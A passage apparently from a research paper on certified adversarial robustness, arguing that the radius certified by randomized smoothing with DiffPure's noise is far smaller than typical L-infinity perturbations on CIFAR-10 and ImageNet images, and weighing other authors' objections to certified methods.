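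The larger problem is that the certified radius is too small. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. With DiffPure's noise, even 100,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of little more than a third of that. Certifying the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball with the same number of copies would take about 2.7 times as much noise, and the classifier would still have to be right on every copy. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, twelve times the radius in Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues' result.

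Kassis et al. and Li et al. both set certified methods aside as too slow for practical use. Kassis et al. add that imperceptible changes can exceed the certified radius, as their own low-frequency perturbations may well do. But within the radius, the guarantee covers both smooth and fine perturbations, including ones nobody has thought to try.
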